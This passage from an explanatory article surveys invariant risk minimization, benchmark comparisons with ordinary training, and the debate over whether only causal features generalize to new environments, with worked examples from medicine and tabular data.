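Here $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are the inputs and outcomes as they occur in environment $e$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error. The aim is to make the worst of these risks as small as possible:

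$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment in which the predictor should work. The developer has data only from the training environments, which form a smaller set, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the worst risk over the training environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this prevents good results on a large or easy group from masking a failure on a small one. But Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, such methods amount to ERM with different weights on the environments, so they will still favor a cue that helps in every training environment.

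They therefore ask for something other than low risk. They split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. The combination $w \circ \Phi$ is an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this is equivalent to

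$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h\big]$$

for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. If $\Phi$ reduces a scan to a score, for example, then patients with the same score must have the same average outcome in each hospital.

The idea comes from invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016. Their method starts with a list of measured variables and tries subsets of it. For each subset, it fits a regression in every environment and checks whether the errors follow the same distribution everywhere. This works for a short list of meaningful variables, but the number of subsets doubles with each variable added. It is also unsuited to images, where no fixed set of pixels is the cause of anything. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead learns the representation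 from the data:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The sum rewards accuracy, as in ERM. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ does better than $w$ in any training environment. The objective must include accuracy because a predictor that ignores its input can be perfectly invariant but useless.

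This problem is hard to solve, since checking each constraint is an optimization in itself. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how quickly the risk in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1, rescaling all the predictions. A gradient of zero means no such small rescaling would reduce the risk. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

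### Two variables and two verdicts

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

$\mathcal{N}(0, s)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $s$. $X_1$ causes $Y$, which causes $X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the illness, and $X_2$ a blood marker that rises with the illness. The task is to predict $Y$ by linear regression, using two training environments with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Standard formulas give the best weights and the resulting errors.

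| Variables used | Best weights at $s = 10$ | Best weights at $s = 20$ | Error variance at $s = 10$ | Error variance at $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps the same weight when $s$ changes. By the invariance test, $X_1$ is therefore the cue to use and $X_2$ is spurious.

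At $s = 10$, the regression on $X_1$ alone has an error variance of 10, about eleven times that of the regression on both variables. The combined predictor also remains accurate when $s$ changes. If a developer fits it at $s = 10$ and keeps those weights ($1/11$ and $10/11$) at $s = 20$, its error variance is 0.99, compared with 20 for $X_1$ alone. The best weights for $s = 20$ are slightly different, but keeping the old ones adds very little error.

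A change in $X_2$ itself is more dangerous. Suppose the noise in the blood marker has variance $v$ instead of 1, perhaps because another laboratory measures it less precisely. With the weights still fixed and $s = 10$, the error variance of the combined predictor is

$$\frac{10 + 100\,v}{121}.$$

This equals 0.91 when $v = 1$ and reaches 10 when $v = 12$. The combined predictor is better than $X_1$ alone when $v$ is below 12 and worse when it is above. A hospital has good reason to use the marker if the noise variance in its laboratories always stays well below twelve times the original value.

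Arjovsky and colleagues reach the opposite verdict from the same data and regressions, only because their $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is far larger. In one of its environments, someone sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, and the combined predictor's squared error exceeds 800 billion. Since $X_2$ may take any value, every predictor that gives it some weight has an unlimited worst-case risk, so the invariant predictor does better on that measure.

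A symptom can also be invariant across environments. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the two groups, but another may look the same. If it does, a model that uses both that symptom and the causes of the disease is as invariant as one that uses only the causes, and it may predict better.

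### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they colored red or green. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Color matched the final label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

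| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The ERM model relied mainly on color and did much worse than guessing once the link between color and label was reversed. The IRM model mostly ignored color and scored within about six points of a model that had no color information. Its training data included only the pictures, their labels, and the environment each picture came from, with nothing to mark color as the cue to avoid.

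Color would have been a good cue for these labels if the test environment had resembled the training ones. With a match rate of 85%, midway between the two training rates, a rule that used only color would have been right 85% of the time, while no rule based on shape could have exceeded 75%. Color is more accurate than shape whenever it matches more than 75% of the labels. In that test environment, IRM would have lost more than ten points of accuracy with no benefit.

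The link varies between 80% and 90% in the training data, so it might vary further, but nothing in the data suggests that it will fall to 10%. The experimenters chose that figure to expose a model that relies on color, which is reasonable in a demonstration. In practice, someone has to judge whether such a reversal is a real danger.

### What the guarantees require

A developer with two hospitals wants to know about all the others. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training environments can imply invariance everywhere, but their theorem covers only linear models. It assumes that the outcome depends on hidden variables $Z_1$ in the same way in every environment:

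$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e).$$

The weights $\gamma$ are fixed, and the noise $\epsilon^e$ is independent of $Z_1^e$. The model receives only $X^e$, a mixture of $Z_1^e$ and other variables $Z_2^e$ whose relation to the outcome may change across environments. The mixing $S$ is linear, and $Z_1^e$ must be recoverable from $X^e$.

The theorem also requires enough environments. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them, the number of training environments must exceed

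$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

For an input of 100 dimensions, that means more than 100 environments if the representation keeps 10 dimensions, and more than 52 if it keeps 50. The environments must also differ in sufficiently independent ways. Two random halves of one dataset don't count as two environments, because they follow the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the developer hoped to find.

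Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, as with the colored digits, but they left the explanation to later work.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, found a condition that also covers nonlinear cases. Suppose a feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. A predictor based on it has the lowest worst-case risk if every environment has a counterpart in which the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. In their example, a dog is photographed on grass, and a photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would give no information about the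 label. If the set of environments includes such studio pictures, the animal's appearance is the right feature to use. The condition identifies the best predictor once someone has specified the full set of environments, but it doesn't guarantee that a few training environments will be enough to find it.

### How IRM fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* showed that IRM's success can depend on the number of training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model of data with two kinds of features: invariant ones, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental ones, whose relation to it varies. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure had to come from the method itself. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise, its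 solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features satisfies IRM's constraint with a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. This condition can be hard to meet in practice, because photographs can differ in lighting, background, camera and much else, while developers often have data from only a handful of places.

The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data and has a nearly optimal score on IRM's penalized objective. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM solution on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy falls almost to zero if the environmental correlations are reversed. The proof shows that such a predictor exists. Training might still find a better one, but a good score on IRM's objective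 is no evidence that it has.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, identified a loophole in IRM. Its definition of invariance compares outcomes only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If a network's representation encodes which environment an input came from, no value occurs in two environments, so the requirement is met trivially. Guo and colleagues built a version of the colored digits in which 90% of the pictures in one training environment had label 1, compared with 10% in the other, and in which color helped to reveal the environment. When the environment's links to label and color were stronger than the link between shape and label, IRM's accuracy in the test environment dropped sharply. The problem doesn't show up in the original Colored MNIST because its two training environments are so alike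 that a network can hardly distinguish them. A pneumonia model could exploit the same loophole by recognizing which hospital an input came from and predicting pneumonia more often for the hospital with sicker patients.

Kamath and colleagues found a fault in the penalty of IRMv1. They reduced the colored digits to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its color, and made the digit the more reliable cue. It matched the label 90% of the time everywhere, while color matched 80% and 75% of the time in the training environments and 10% in the test. They then calculated the average loss of the ideal solution to each training objective, counting half the squared error:

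| Predictor | Loss, color matches 80% | Loss, color matches 75% | Loss, color matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the linear constraint behind IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version relies on color even more than ERM does. Its constraint requires only that multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not reduce the error in any environment. A predictor that mixes digit and color in the right proportions can meet this requirement without being invariant. Adding training environments would not help if color matched the label more than 72% of the time in each.

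All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers in this example and differ only in their confidence, so the failure is milder than the losses might suggest. In networks trained on real colored digits under these conditions, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. Kamath and colleagues also showed that exact invariance is fragile. When they shifted the probabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error could, the linear version of IRM produced a useless predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but nobody had a principled way to choose it.

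### A fair race with ordinary training

The original result also depends on how $\lambda$ and other settings were chosen. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried many random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across both the training and test environments. In real use, nobody has labeled data from the test environment to make that choice.

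Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also helped invent IRM, compared nine training methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their testbed, DomainBed, covered seven collections of images, including the camera-trap pictures and Colored MNIST. They held out each environment in turn, trained on the rest, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of them. When they chose settings using held-out pictures from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%.

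The Colored MNIST results show how much the selection procedure matters. They are averages over the choice of held-out environment, so they differ from the figures in the original experiment.

| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| On held-out pictures from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| By leaving out one training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| On pictures from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

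Invariant risk minimization (IRM) had a large advantage only when the experimenters used the test environment to choose its settings. Otherwise, settings that let a network use color look best, because color predicts the labels in the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They also noted that every method assumes some form of invariance across environments, and that these assumptions cannot be tested in advance.

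The search for stable cues may still be worthwhile despite ERM's lead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ERM a larger network than earlier studies used and trained it on randomly cropped, flipped and recolored pictures. They describe these alterations as a way to remove features. Recoloring pictures at random, for example, makes color less useful as a cue. A developer who does this has already decided that color should not matter and built that invariance into the data by hand.

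### Newer results

The benchmark results have changed little since. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ERM on pooled data "a persistent puzzle" and quotes a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version, outperformed all recent competing methods on DomainBed. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) attribute the disappointing results of other methods to their theory, which typically assumes many diverse environments or some knowledge of the target. With only a few environments, a developer cannot verify the conditions that would guarantee success, and trying to enforce them may even discard information that a predictor needs in new environments. Vuong and colleagues found that methods that combine several networks or average their weights are an exception, and some of these clearly outperform ERM.

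Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, offer another explanation, which is that stable cues often contain only part of the information needed to predict the outcome. In their example, the outcome is the sum of two causes plus noise, and only one cause, $C_2$, is visible. A third variable, $X$, equals $C_1 - C_2$ plus separate noise, so it carries information about the hidden cause $C_1$ even though it does not affect the outcome. Both causes and both noise terms have variance 1. If a developer fits the predictors before anything shifts, the mean squared error is 2 with $C_2$ alone and 1.5 with $X$ added. If the hidden cause then rises by 4 on average, the error climbs to 18 with $C_2$ alone but only to 5.5 with both, because $X$ reflects part of the change. If instead $X$ is contaminated by additional noise of variance 16, the error stays at 2 with $C_2$ alone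 and rises to 5.5 with both. No fixed choice of cues is best under both shifts, because $X$ helps in the first and hurts in the second. Even the predictor that uses only the visible cause isn't invariant here, since its predictions get worse when the hidden cause shifts.

Zuo and Wang propose choosing the cues separately for each environment. Their method checks each environment's unlabeled inputs for signs that $X$ has become unreliable, such as a larger variance or a weaker correlation with $C_2$. This improved predictions in simulations and two applications, though only slightly in one that used census data on income. The method requires training environments in which the proxy sometimes failed, and it cannot work if a harmless shift and a harmful one change the inputs in the same way.

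A few labeled examples from the new environment can also settle the choice. Kostin and colleagues studied the case where a developer has several candidate predictors, each invariant under a different assumption about what has changed. If the best candidate's risk is lower than the others' by a margin $\Delta$, the number of labeled examples needed to identify it grows roughly as $1/\Delta$. With far fewer, no procedure can identify it reliably, even with unlimited data from the old environment. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so knowing what stays invariant helps most when the new environment is very different from the old.

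The most favorable recent evidence for IRM comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared IRM with ERM on three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling romances from thrillers by their plots. They added a shortcut to each task in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, or selecting examples in which a feature happened to agree with the label. In all nine combinations, the shortcut was more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and its relationship to the label was reversed in the test data. IRM beat ERM every time on the reversed data, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it trailed ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

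These experiments avoided two of the known difficulties. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the network had little freedom to exploit loopholes, and they built the environments to expose the shortcut. They recount that Dranker and colleagues applied IRM to MNLI in 2021 and saw little benefit when they treated its natural genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations, as environments. IRM worked better when Dranker and colleagues built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. IRM therefore seems to work best when someone already suspects a particular cue and can arrange the data so that its link to the label varies.

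The tests on which ERM does well may be unrepresentative in the opposite way. Zuo and Wang cite Salaudeen and colleagues' argument that many benchmarks favor ERM because the spurious correlations it relies on hold in all of their environments. If so, both sets of results are correct, and they differ on IRM because the experimenters chose different environments.

### Who chooses the environments

Data rarely come with a natural division into environments. A developer may sort scans by hospital, year or scanner type, and each choice can expose some cues and miss others. If all the hospitals bought the same scanner, a trace that it leaves in the image will look stable across hospitals. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes more generally that a spurious feature can appear invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. Passing the test therefore shows only that the cue holds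 across the differences between the environments collected.

Adding more and more environments creates the opposite problem. No cue holds in every conceivable environment, so a test that required this would leave no legitimate signals. Arjovsky and colleagues are open to this objection because they allow hypothetical environments, even ones "where we switch off the Sun". Koyama and Yamaguchi consider pictures taken in total darkness. Every picture is black, so even the animal's appearance no longer has its usual relation to the label, and the problem has no reasonable solution.

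Arjovsky and colleagues reply by restricting the set to valid interventions. An intervention changes how one or more variables arise, and it is valid if it meets three conditions:

1. The causal relations still contain no loops.
2. The average outcome, given its direct causes, stays the same.
3. The variance of the outcome, given those causes, stays within a finite range.

In the regression example, the allowed environments can differ in any way in how $X_1$ or $X_2$ arises, and to a limited extent in the noise of $Y$, but $X_1$ must produce $Y$ in the same way in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues state that, across all these environments, a predictor is invariant exactly when it has the lowest worst-case risk, and exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the outcome.

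That answers the objection mathematically, but it assumes a causal model and decides the status of $X_2$ before anyone has looked at how the predictor will be used. The changes the definition allows also may not be the likely ones. A new treatment may alter how exposure leads to illness, which the definition rules out, while a well-run laboratory may keep the blood marker's noise constant for years. In that situation, a doctor has more reason to worry about $X_1$ than about $X_2$.

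Koyama and Yamaguchi use the task to decide which environments to include. In their example, the goal is to name the animal in any picture that shows most of its body clearly. This includes studio pictures but excludes pictures taken in darkness, so the predictor should go by the animal's appearance. If the set contained only animals photographed in their natural habitats, the background would always add information, and the best predictor would use it. A phone app that anyone can point at any animal needs the wider set, but a survey that photographs wildlife only where it lives may do better with the narrower one and a predictor that also uses background cues such as grass.

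## Does the cue have to be a cause?

Under the conditions that Arjovsky and colleagues set for valid environments, a predictor is invariant across all of them only if it uses the direct causes of the outcome and nothing else. This suggests that a cue is legitimate if it causes the outcome and that any other cue is a shortcut. Applying this criterion doesn't require a list of environments, and it fits the statistical meaning of "spurious".

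### Four relations between a cue and an outcome

A cue can predict an outcome because it causes the outcome, because the outcome causes it, because something else causes both, or by chance. The moon provides an example of each. Three of the four examples come from Bell and Wang, and the second row of the table reverses the first.

| Relation | Cue | Outcome | Would changing the cue change the outcome? | Does the link hold in new data? |
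|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Phase of the moon | Range of the tide | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | Range of the tide | Phase of the moon | No | Yes |
| Shared cause | Brightness of the night | Range of the tide | No | Yes, where moonlight is the main light |
| Chance | Phase of the moon | Air quality | No | No |

If the air was worse around full moon in a small sample only by chance, the pattern will disappear in a second sample. The other three links reflect how the world works, so they will persist with more data.

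The brightness of the night can still help predict the size of the tides, even though floodlighting a beach would not raise them. The largest tides come around both full and new moon, when the nights are brightest and darkest, so the relation is a curve, which a model can learn. Clouds and street lamps would make brightness less reliable, while the phase of the moon is a usable cue in any weather. A non-causal cue can therefore be stable and useful, although it can fail in more ways than a causal one.

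### The argument for using only causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theory behind the criterion before testing it. Its premises are:

1. The outcome arises from its direct causes through a mechanism that is the same in every environment.
2. The model's inputs include all of those direct causes.
3. A new environment differs from the old ones only because something has changed the inputs, possibly by a very large amount.
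4. The developer wants the lowest error in the worst such environment.

It follows that the best predictor is the one that reproduces the mechanism. If $\theta$ stands for the predictor's settings and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the set of environments that changes to the inputs can produce, then

$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \, \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \, \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big].$$

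The reasoning is valid, but each premise can fail. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists do not expect causal relations to be universal. Smaller classes, for example, improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California. Datasets about people rarely record every cause of an outcome. Changes between environments may also be mild, in which case a non-causal cue can remain the better predictor, as the blood marker did in the regression with $X_1$ and $X_2$. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal features were the best choice only under a strong shift.

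Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that every other cue fails. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an artificial example with two training environments and a new one. A predictor that combined the direct causes with an unstable feature was wrong only 1% and 4% of the time in training but 49% of the time in the new environment. A predictor that used only the direct causes was wrong 20% of the time in all three. A third predictor had a small error in every environment, though it used only an effect of the outcome, because the outcome produced that effect in the same way in each.

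### Diagnosis works backwards from effects

A legitimate signal does not have to be a cause of what the model predicts. The shadow on a chest X-ray, for example, is an effect of pneumonia. A model restricted to causes would have to ignore the X-ray and predict pneumonia from such things as age, smoking and contact with sick people. That restriction would rule out all of radiology, so it is more useful to ask how cues like the shadow behave when conditions change.

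*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced the distinction that most later work uses. Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, and anticausal prediction infers a cause from its effect. According to the paper, anticausal prediction may seem unnatural but is everywhere in machine learning. In handwriting recognition, for instance, a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image, and the model has to infer the intention from the image.

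Their main assumption is that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect, $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$, carries no information about how common the cause is, $P(\text{cause})$, so one can change without the other. In their example, splicing (the process by which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages) may work in much the same way across species even though the genomes differ.

In causal prediction, a change in the inputs therefore gives no reason to expect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation that a model learns. In anticausal prediction, the stable part is $P(X \mid Y)$, and $P(Y \mid X)$ depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose that a finding appears on the scans of 90% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it, in every hospital. If a share $p$ of the patients has the disease, Bayes' rule gives

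$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

A person with the finding has an 82% chance of being ill in a clinic where one patient in five is ill, but a 15% chance in a screening program where one person in a hundred is. Under invariant risk minimization (IRM), the finding is not an invariant cue, because the average outcome for people with the finding differs between the two places. Yet the disease produces the finding in the same way in both.

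As a remedy, Schölkopf and colleagues propose learning how the outcome produces the input and then applying Bayes' rule with the outcome's new rate. Under suitable conditions, a developer can work out the new rate without labels. In the example, the share of scans that show the finding is $0.05 + 0.85\,p$, where $p$ is the share of people with the disease. If 5.85% of the scans in the screening program show the finding, then 1% of the people have the disease. The calculation is wrong if the link from disease to finding has changed, perhaps because the program catches milder cases or uses another scanner.

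The direction of prediction also affects whether unlabeled data can help. If the inputs are causes, more unlabeled examples give no information about how they produce the outcome. If the inputs are effects, more examples may help, because scans of sick and healthy people, for instance, might form separate clusters even without labels. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recalls that this work began with the intuition that a classifier built on causal mechanisms should be robust. It also recalls the discovery that many classifiers were predicting causes from effects.

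### What the label records

Whether a task is anticausal depends on where its labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Irma has heard Schölkopf explain that recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal. Eric replies that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because the model predicts labels that people assigned after looking at the pictures. Developers often have several people label each picture so that the label hardly depends on who assigned it. The relation between pixels and labels should then be much the same everywhere, and Irma concludes that this is why empirical risk minimization (ERM) works so well. But she adds that some labels do not come from the input, such as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

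Both are right about the digits, because the writer's intention causes the pixels and the pixels cause the reader's judgment. If someone writes a 7 that looks like a 1, the correct label depends on whether the label is supposed to record what the writer intended or what a reader sees.

In medical imaging, how to judge an unexpected cue depends partly on how the scans were labeled. If radiologists labeled them only by looking, a pattern they cannot see had no direct influence on the labels. If the pattern still predicts the labels, something else must connect the two. The disease may produce both the pattern and a sign that radiologists can see, or the pattern may come from a scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. If the labels come from biopsies, the tumor itself may have produced the pattern, and whether radiologists can see a cue has no bearing on whether it is informative.

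### Sixteen tasks with named features

Pixels have no obvious causal role, but tables of facts about people do, because experts can judge which facts are likely causes. Nastl and Hardt used 16 such tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each came with natural environments, such as different groups of people. After consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, they sorted the features into overlapping groups:

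- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences them.
- Arguably causal features include all of those, plus features that may also be influenced by the outcome and features that plausibly have an effect on it.
- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome. Only five of the tasks had any.

In the diabetes task, for example, the environments were racial groups, and the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits or gain weight after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease were anticausal. So was health insurance, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

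Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models of many types, chose their settings on data from the training environments, and tested them on new data from both those environments and new ones. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate in both the training and the new environments, within the margin of error. Models with the longer list of arguably causal features also did at least as well as those with only the strictly causal ones in every task. Using only causal features did not protect models against a loss of accuracy in the new environment either, and in seven tasks the models with all the features lost significantly less.

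The most surprising result is that adding the anticausal features, which are effects of the outcome being predicted, to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. On their own, the anticausal features did no better in the training environments than always giving the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

Methods designed to find causal structure did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough environments to run them, IRM and related methods did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search data for causes usually found none, and one listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

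One reason for the result is that the causal lists were very short, so the comparison was partly between a lot of information and very little. For predicting deaths in hospital, the causal list contained 5 of 7,491 features. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features mostly just predicted the more common outcome. Nastl and Hardt tried to rule out mistakes in how they sorted the features by removing or adding one feature at a time, and by testing 500 random subsets of features per task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those better subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

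A research group that favors causal models got a similar result in intensive care. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only the direct causes selected by a search algorithm. On patients from other sources, a version that used all the variables did even better. The paper suggests that non-causal variables may contain information that the recorded causes miss.

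Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theorem's premises describe data like these, though they do not dispute the theorem itself. Their explanation for their result is that every environment may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If so, the best predictor in one environment is also the best in the others, and a developer should use whatever improves it. They also note that earlier research suggests causal methods do help in predicting deaths after a hospital has changed its clinical information system.

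### Stable effects and unstable causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, defend the theory by re-examining Nastl and Hardt's plots, which show how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. In the three datasets where causal features had fallen furthest behind, this relation barely changed for many of the non-causal features, so using them did not make a model's predictions worse. It changed a great deal for several of the supposed causes, including place of birth and race in the income task.

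Machlanski and colleagues infer that either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified these features or something unrecorded was interfering. They add a small simulation in which an outcome $y$ depends on a causal feature $x$ and a set of features $\mathbf{r}$ that they call non-causal:

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The number $s$ controls the link between $\mathbf{r}$ and the outcome, and equals 1 in training. A model with all the features did better than a model with only $x$ when $s$ was still 1 in the test, but worse when $s$ had flipped to $-1$.

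The equation also shows how much change it takes to reverse the ranking. Suppose that $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent and average zero, and that $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ has variance $V$. The expected squared error is then

$$1 + (1 - s)^2 V \ \text{ with all the features}, \qquad 1 + s^2 V \ \text{ with } x \text{ alone}.$$

The model with all the features performs better as long as $s$ is above one half, so ignoring the other features helps only if the link to them loses more than half its strength. The example is an odd one for a debate about causes, however. The simulation varies stability, and most definitions would count both $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ as causes, because the equation generates $y$ equally directly from each.

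This reply explains the benchmark results well, though it covers only three of the 16 datasets and adds no new real data. It also weakens the criterion it is meant to defend. If any feature that shifts must have been misclassified or confounded, then "causes are stable" is true by definition and can't help a developer choose features in advance. If experts and algorithms both fail to identify the stable causes in a table with named columns, they are unlikely to do better with pixels. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that causality offers more than a rule for selecting features, and they accept that a model predicting an illness from its symptoms would do worse if it used only causes.

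### Hidden confounders that shift

A genuine cause can look unstable when a hidden confounder changes between environments. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) expresses the relation between the inputs $X$ and the outcome $Y$ as an average over the hidden factor, here called $U$:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, U = u)\, P(U = u \mid X).$$

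Even if the mechanism $P(Y \mid X, U)$ never changes, the relation between $X$ and $Y$ that a model can observe changes when different values of $U$ become common.

Pooling the data can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose $Y = X - 2U$, where each environment has its own fixed value of $U$ and $X$ varies around that value. Within any one environment, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1. Across environments, the average of $Y$ falls by 1 for every increase of 1 in the average of $X$. A model trained on the pooled data may learn that $X$ lowers $Y$, although $X$ causes $Y$ to rise.

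In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that such shifts explain why models that use all the features do well. In a simulated case of Simpson's paradox, a regression on $X$ alone and IRM both learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of $X$, recovered the right direction, and adding a feature that reflected the hidden factor improved the predictions further. As in Zuo and Wang's example, the non-causal cue stands in for a cause that nobody recorded. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and the use of food stamps, and other household features may reveal something about those policies.

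They also trained five kinds of models on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, using the same lists of features. The table gives the average accuracy in new environments.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
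| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalizes unequal risks across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Reddy and colleagues showed the same figures when presenting the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Every method did better with all the features than with the causal ones alone. But with XGBoost, nearly all the gain came from the arguably causal features, and three of the five methods did slightly worse once the remaining features were added. These results suggest that the strict list did worse mainly because it left out likely causes, and that features that are clearly not causes made little difference. The averages come from randomly chosen, untuned settings, so differences of a point or less mean little.

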